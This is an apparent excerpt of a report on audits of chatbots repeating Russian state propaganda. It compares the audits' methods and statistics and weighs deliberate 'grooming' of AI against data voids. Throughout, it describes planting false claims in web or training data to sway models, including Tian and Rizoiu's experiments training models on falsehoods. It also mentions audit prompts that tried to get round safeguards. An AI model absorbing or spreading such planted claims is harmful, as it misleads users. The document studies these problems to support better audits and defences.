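Claude attributed the claim that Volnoye had been captured to the Russian defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A test that uses each question only once could therefore rate the same model as safe or unsafe by chance.

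The researchers chose questions on which good sources were scarce, so the 70% figure doesn't show how often chatbots repeat Russian claims in ordinary use. The 128 answers also provide less information than answers to 128 different questions would. If the researchers asked every question eight times, as they did the one about Volnoye, there were only 16 questions. The difference in warnings is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the one-point difference in repetition is too small to support any conclusion.

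The sources behind the answers were also hard to trace. One of Claude's two ways of searching produced no citations, so the researchers had to look for sources in the text of its answers as well as in its links. Claude read more pages per answer than Mistral, including more from high-risk Russian sites, but used fewer state-linked sites in its answers.

### Blocking 191 sites

The Global Disinformation Index also tried an exclusion list of 191 sites with Claude. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one answer with it.

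The list had no detectable effect on whether Claude agreed with the claims. Claude agreed in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Treating each answer as a separate observation, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 31 points in the same direction to 14 in the opposite direction. A test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the list cut agreement from about 35% to 8% or less. Detecting a fall by half would take about 95 answers in each condition, or perhaps fewer if the analysis paired answers to matching questions.

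So the test shows that the list removed the sites, but not whether it made the answers more accurate. A small effect would be unsurprising, since exclusion lists for training data also miss copies of the excluded material on other sites. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a May 2025 NewsGuard audit in which some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated the same Russian claims from other unreliable sources.

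NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims could deal with those other sources. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims, while ten leading chatbots gave false answers to a fifth of the same prompts. NewsGuard sells this data. The result doesn't show how well the data would work against a new story about Halvik that no analyst has catalogued.

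### What the companies say they do

AI and search companies describe some of their measures but publish little evidence of how well those measures work. Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Bing would lower RT and Sputnik in its rankings and return links to them only when a user clearly meant to visit those sites. People who want to read what Russia is saying can still find these outlets, but the policy covers only the outlets it names, not the many sites that copy them.

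Google has come closest to warning about data voids directly. In 2022, it extended its search notices to cases where its systems had little confidence in the overall quality of the results. In 2024, its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, included advice to put glue on pizza. Google responded by restricting the use of satire and user-written posts, and said that it already aimed not to show the summaries for hard news. Withholding a summary keeps the model from restating a planted claim, but users still see the search results.

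OpenAI responded to ISD's 2025 audit of chatbots' sources by distinguishing search results, which it said ChatGPT clearly identifies, from text its models produce without searching. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to fix the search index or the model, but it matters less to a user who reads only the answer.

The most common measure is a general notice that answers may be wrong or out of date. Sadeghi argues that chatbots' confident tone makes users likely to believe them anyway. The same notice also appears under every answer, so it can't help a user tell a well-supported reply about Halvik's water from one that is based entirely on the *Courier*.

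## Testing whether chatbots repeat planted claims

Finding out whether a chatbot still repeats planted claims despite these defences requires asking it about those claims and grading its answers. Researchers and journalists have published several such audits since March 2025. Each used its own questions and definition of failure, so their headline figures don't measure the same thing.

### Six audits

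NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on claims that the Pravda network had spread, and reported the best-known figure for how often chatbots repeat such claims, 33%. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and reported 5%. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the think tank ISD, examined only the sources that chatbots cited. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported on tests that Miller led for Demos, using claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the US broadcaster NPR, describes an experiment it ran with NewsGuard in summer 2026.

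The largest audit by far, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots and languages | Web search | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 claims from its own catalogue, each asked in three ways | 10 chatbots; the published examples are in English | On for most | A company that sells the catalogue to AI developers |
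| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions about Pravda's claims | 4 chatbots; English | Available | Academics, without funding for the study |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on 5 topics | 4 chatbots; English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Answers cited web pages | ISD, with support from the European Media and Information Fund |
| Miller, for Demos | 50 claims from 10 articles by one sanctioned group | 5 models; English, French, German | Answers cited web pages | A think tank |
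| NPR | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, each asked in two ways | 6 chatbots; English | On | A broadcaster and NewsGuard |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, which software wrote from propaganda and news reports | 5 models; the article names no language | Some answers cited websites | Princeton researchers, who want businesses to support such tools |

The results depend on what each team counted against a chatbot:

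| Audit | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 33.6% repeated it, 18.2% gave no real answer, 48.2% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Confirming the claim | 5% confirmed it; 8% linked to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Miller, for Demos | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6%; another 30.9% discussed the subject without identifying the source as sanctioned |
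| NPR | Anything short of a clear and correct debunking | About a quarter |
| Greene and Shapiro | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative (they scored citations and one-sided answers separately) | Under 10% |

### Why the results differ

The wording of the questions accounts for part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Another third assumed that the false claim was true. Such prompts show how easily a propagandist could misuse a chatbot, but not how it answers honest questions. In the ISD audit, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a fixed opinion. One of those requests asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks.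 flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post attacking the Demos report, complains that the report relied on leading questions about made-up stories, which is a fair objection to treating 16.6% as the rate in everyday use.

Results also depend on which claims are tested. The Global Disinformation Index got its figure of about 70% by picking subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Greene and Shapiro drew some of their questions from Kremlin narratives and others from ordinary news about Ukraine, and the models agreed with propaganda even less often on the ordinary questions.

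The audits also score answers differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that local media have reported fuel in Halvik's water but no official source has confirmed it, and links to the *Courier*. NewsGuard's rule would count this as misinformation, because the chatbot repeated the claim, even with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues would pass it, since the chatbot didn't confirm the story. NPR would probably call it "muddled", which it counts as a failure. The ISD audit would count it if analysts had tied the *Courier* to the Russian state, even if the chatbot had called the story a hoax.

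NPR's examples show why a warning is hard to score. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, after many users would have stopped reading.

Audits that count citations are easy to misread. ISD counted only sources for its 18% figure, but Riddle, an online magazine about Russia, describes the figure as answers with "traces of pro-Kremlin narratives" or links to such sources. Telling a chatbot to cite sources can also inflate the count. FDD (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, reports that 57% of answers cited "state-aligned" media, a category that included Al Jazeera. Every prompt in the study ended by telling the chatbot to cite its sources. If each citation had an 8% chance of being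 state-aligned, an answer with two citations would have a 15% chance of including at least one such source, and an answer with ten would have a 57% chance.

Citation counts can also miss propaganda. *SWARM* (2026) assessed the content of 2,183 pages that four search engines returned for queries in nine languages about pro-Kremlin narratives. Judging the pages by outlet instead missed most of those that supported a narrative, because many were on mainstream sites.

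Models change between audits too. The chatbots NewsGuard tested in early 2025 debunked 48% of claims, and those NPR tested in July 2026 debunked about three-quarters. The difference can't all be credited to better models, because NPR left out the malign prompts, tested fewer chatbots and added Chinese and Iranian claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a developer-only model that has since been retired. Mistral said its raw model lacked the context checks in its finished product. These objections limit what the Demos figures show about popular chatbots, although other companies build products on raw models.

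Opaque selection of questions is a better explanation than small samples for why earlier audits exaggerated the problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise both in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, but they mainly blame small samples. That can't be the main reason, because a small sample makes a result less precise but the error can go in either direction. Alyukov and colleagues also got a much lower figure than NewsGuard from slightly fewer answers.

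### The margin of error in a small audit

Alyukov and colleagues found that 21 of 416 answers supported a false claim, or 5.05%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit such a count reasonably well. For small percentages, the Wilson interval is better than the usual "plus or minus" formula, which can produce a lower limit below zero. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96, its limits are:

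(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.0505 and *n* = 416, this gives (0.0551 ± 0.0215) ÷ 1.0092, or 3.3% to 7.6%.

That range is too narrow because it treats every answer as independent evidence. The researchers had only 13 questions and asked each one 32 times (four chatbots, two locations and four runs). They noticed that several chatbots tended to fail on the same questions. To allow for this, an auditor can divide the number of answers by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per question. ρ ranges from 0, if answers to the same question are no more alike than any others, to 1, if they are always the same.

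| Assumed ρ | Answers are worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 416 separate answers | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 0.3 | about 40 | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 1 | 13 | 0.7% to 30% |

With ρ at 0.3, NewsGuard's result of 33% has an interval of about 22% to 48%. This doesn't overlap with the interval for the other audit, which found 5%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Small audits are even less reliable for ranking chatbots. NPR asked each one 30 questions. If a chatbot debunked 23 of them, its 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to 88%, even if the questions were independent. With 6,000 questions, Greene and Shapiro have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct a systematic error. Software has to grade that many answers. If it caught 90% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 3% of good ones, it would report a 5% rate of bad answers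 as about 7%.

### Deliberate grooming or a shortage of sources?

NewsGuard says Pravda is "deliberately infiltrating" the material that chatbots retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence for this and blame data voids. Both explanations can apply to the same case, because grooming is about what a publisher intends, while a data void helps explain why a search finds that publisher's pages. Riddle argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because falsehoods do best on obscure subjects until somebody rebuts them.

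NewsGuard's evidence that Pravda deliberately targets AI is suggestive at best. One of Pravda's English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month, against 14.4 million for RT's site, which NewsGuard treats as a sign that people are not the main audience. But the site may just have failed to attract readers. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy whom investigators have linked to CopyCop, telling Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The quote is good evidence of Dougan's own ambitions, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he has any role in running Pravda.

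Demos offers similar evidence about the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to Miller, 98% of the pages Demos examined gave AI crawlers unlimited access to their text. However, more than 90% of misinformation sites don't disallow any AI crawlers, so open access alone doesn't indicate a deliberate choice.

The evidence for data voids is also weaker than it seems. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make links to Pravda appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They found such links in 34 answers, all to narrow questions that they either took from NewsGuard or wrote themselves about details that only Pravda had published. But they asked only three broad questions, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. A campaign that succeeded by filling data voids would have produced the same pattern.

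They acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin sources whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a network that copies millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them, and a propagandist can create a new void by inventing an event. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which could be true whether or not the network targets voids deliberately.

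An audit in April 2025 also could not show much about grooming through training data. Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, according to DFRLab. The models in use in spring 2025 had probably learned very little from the network, whatever its operators intended, though later models may have learned more.

An auditor could separate the explanations with four further tests:

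- **Turn off web search.** If the chatbot still repeats a claim that only the network and its copies have published, it probably learned the claim in training. Verbatim-completion tests can add evidence if the model's developer has released a base version.
- **Save the retrieved pages and run the question again without the network's pages.** If the false answer disappears, those pages were responsible. If it remains, the chatbot found the claim elsewhere or already knew it.
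- **Add one accurate report to the saved pages.** If that is enough to correct the answer, the shortage of reliable sources was decisive.
- **Compare the network's subjects with those of the channels it copies.** If the network chooses poorly covered subjects more often than its sources do, somebody may be looking for data voids.

Planning documents, such as those for Project 2026, are much better evidence of what the publisher wanted than these tests, none of which would prove it. A chatbot company can act without knowing the motive, because the second and third tests show whether it should block the network or find better sources.

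### What a direct question can miss

Most audits ask a chatbot about a false claim and grade the answer. Tian and Rizoiu examined whether that answer predicts what a model does when it has to use the claim in another task. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies on true ones.

Each model then played a guessing game with a computer program, which had a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, then used a fixed rule to pick the city that best fitted the answers. The model never saw the full board, and its training included nothing about the game. Because the rule was fixed, any change in the city picked had to come from the model's answers.

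After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models rated the false capital as more probable than the true one in 96% to 100% of direct tests. But their answers in the game led to the false capital on only 3% to 21% of boards, 2 to 14 percentage points more than for the copies trained on true statements. A direct test alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated the effect on these decisions.

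When models were trained on half as many false statements, direct tests also missed some of the damage. In those tests, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an auditor would have passed them on those countries. But the smaller model's choice had switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those involved countries on which it would have passed. For the larger model, the figure was 12 of 18. Two copies trained on true statements differed from each other in this way on only about three boards for the smaller model and one or two for the larger.

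One of Tian and Rizoiu's results is relevant to the advice to repair models by training them on corrections. They took a small model that had learned false capitals instead of the true ones and trained it on the true ones. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the game picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, worse than random choice (12.5%). A copy that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training.

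The game picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random, so the damage doesn't mean that the corrected model had retained the false capitals. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, as web data usually would, and accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Developers can still use corrections, but they need to test the repaired model on practical tasks as well as direct questions.

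The bushfire experiment found a similar problem with real disinformation. Of the 15 answers that mentioned arson arrests, only seven gave the posts' figure of 183. The others included figures such as 133, 18 and 13, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed eight of the 15. Requests for a public briefing produced the false story in seven of nine answers.

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training continued, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but the number of comparisons on the wrong side of a threshold rose slightly, from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, so the posts weren't the only cause.

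A model can also slant an account without getting any facts wrong. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can seem neutral on standard tests of factual accuracy but still show consistent leanings in how they frame the Russia–Ukraine war and which place names they use. An auditor who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss this.

### Designing a better audit

An auditor needs one set of ordinary questions that resemble what people ask and another of adversarial questions that assume or promote a false claim. The auditor should report the results separately, because a combined percentage would depend on how many questions of each kind were included. The auditor should decide how to select the claims before testing begins, and should include some that are surprising but true, because otherwise a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

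A benchmark from the Estonian Language Institute ranks models on how well they avoid taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). If this criterion is applied literally, a chatbot could score well by evading a question about a false claim that it ought to correct.

Testers should ask each question with search on and with search off, in several languages. The ISD audit found only small differences between five western European languages, but a test without Russian or Chinese would miss the large gaps that other researchers have found. Chatbots can perform worse even in a language with plenty of reliable sources. In a related audit of information about voting in the 2026 US election, Greene and Shapiro found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than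 in English.

Repeating a question shows whether the answer is stable. Gemini's answers in the April 2025 audit differed between runs in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% or 4% for the other chatbots. But after two or three runs, new claims are more useful than further repeats. To estimate a failure rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 460 independent claims. Asking about each claim in two ways, in three languages, with search on and off, and running each question twice would produce 11,040 answers per chatbot. Reading them at one a minute would take 184 hours. Software can grade most of them if people grade a random sample to measure the software's errors, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer.

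Developers can isolate the effect of planted text by training one copy of a model on the suspect pages and another on the same amount of harmless text on similar subjects. Comparing only with the original model can mislead. Tian and Rizoiu found that training a model on falsehoods about the spleen lowered its score on a general knowledge test by eight percentage points, but training on true statements lowered it almost as much, with a difference of only 0.2 points. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the Chinese state media study, shows results for general web text alongside those for state media for the same reason.

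Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but they can compare it with an ordinary search engine. NPR found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search results did, while the AI summaries above the results left them unchallenged more often. NPR counted a page of search results as passing if at least one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the false claim. A user might not click on that link, so the comparison probably favored search engines.

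The auditor should score repeating, citing and correcting a claim separately, and note whether a correction comes at the start or near the end of the answer. Greene and Shapiro found that a different chatbot did best on each of their measures. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. Some tasks should test for the claim without raising it, for example by asking for a briefing on Halvik's public services without mentioning water.

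Auditors need to publish their questions so that others can check the work, but companies may then fix the published examples without fixing the underlying problem. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. An auditor can publish half of the questions with the results and keep the other half for the next round. If a chatbot then improves only on the published half, its maker has probably corrected individual answers.
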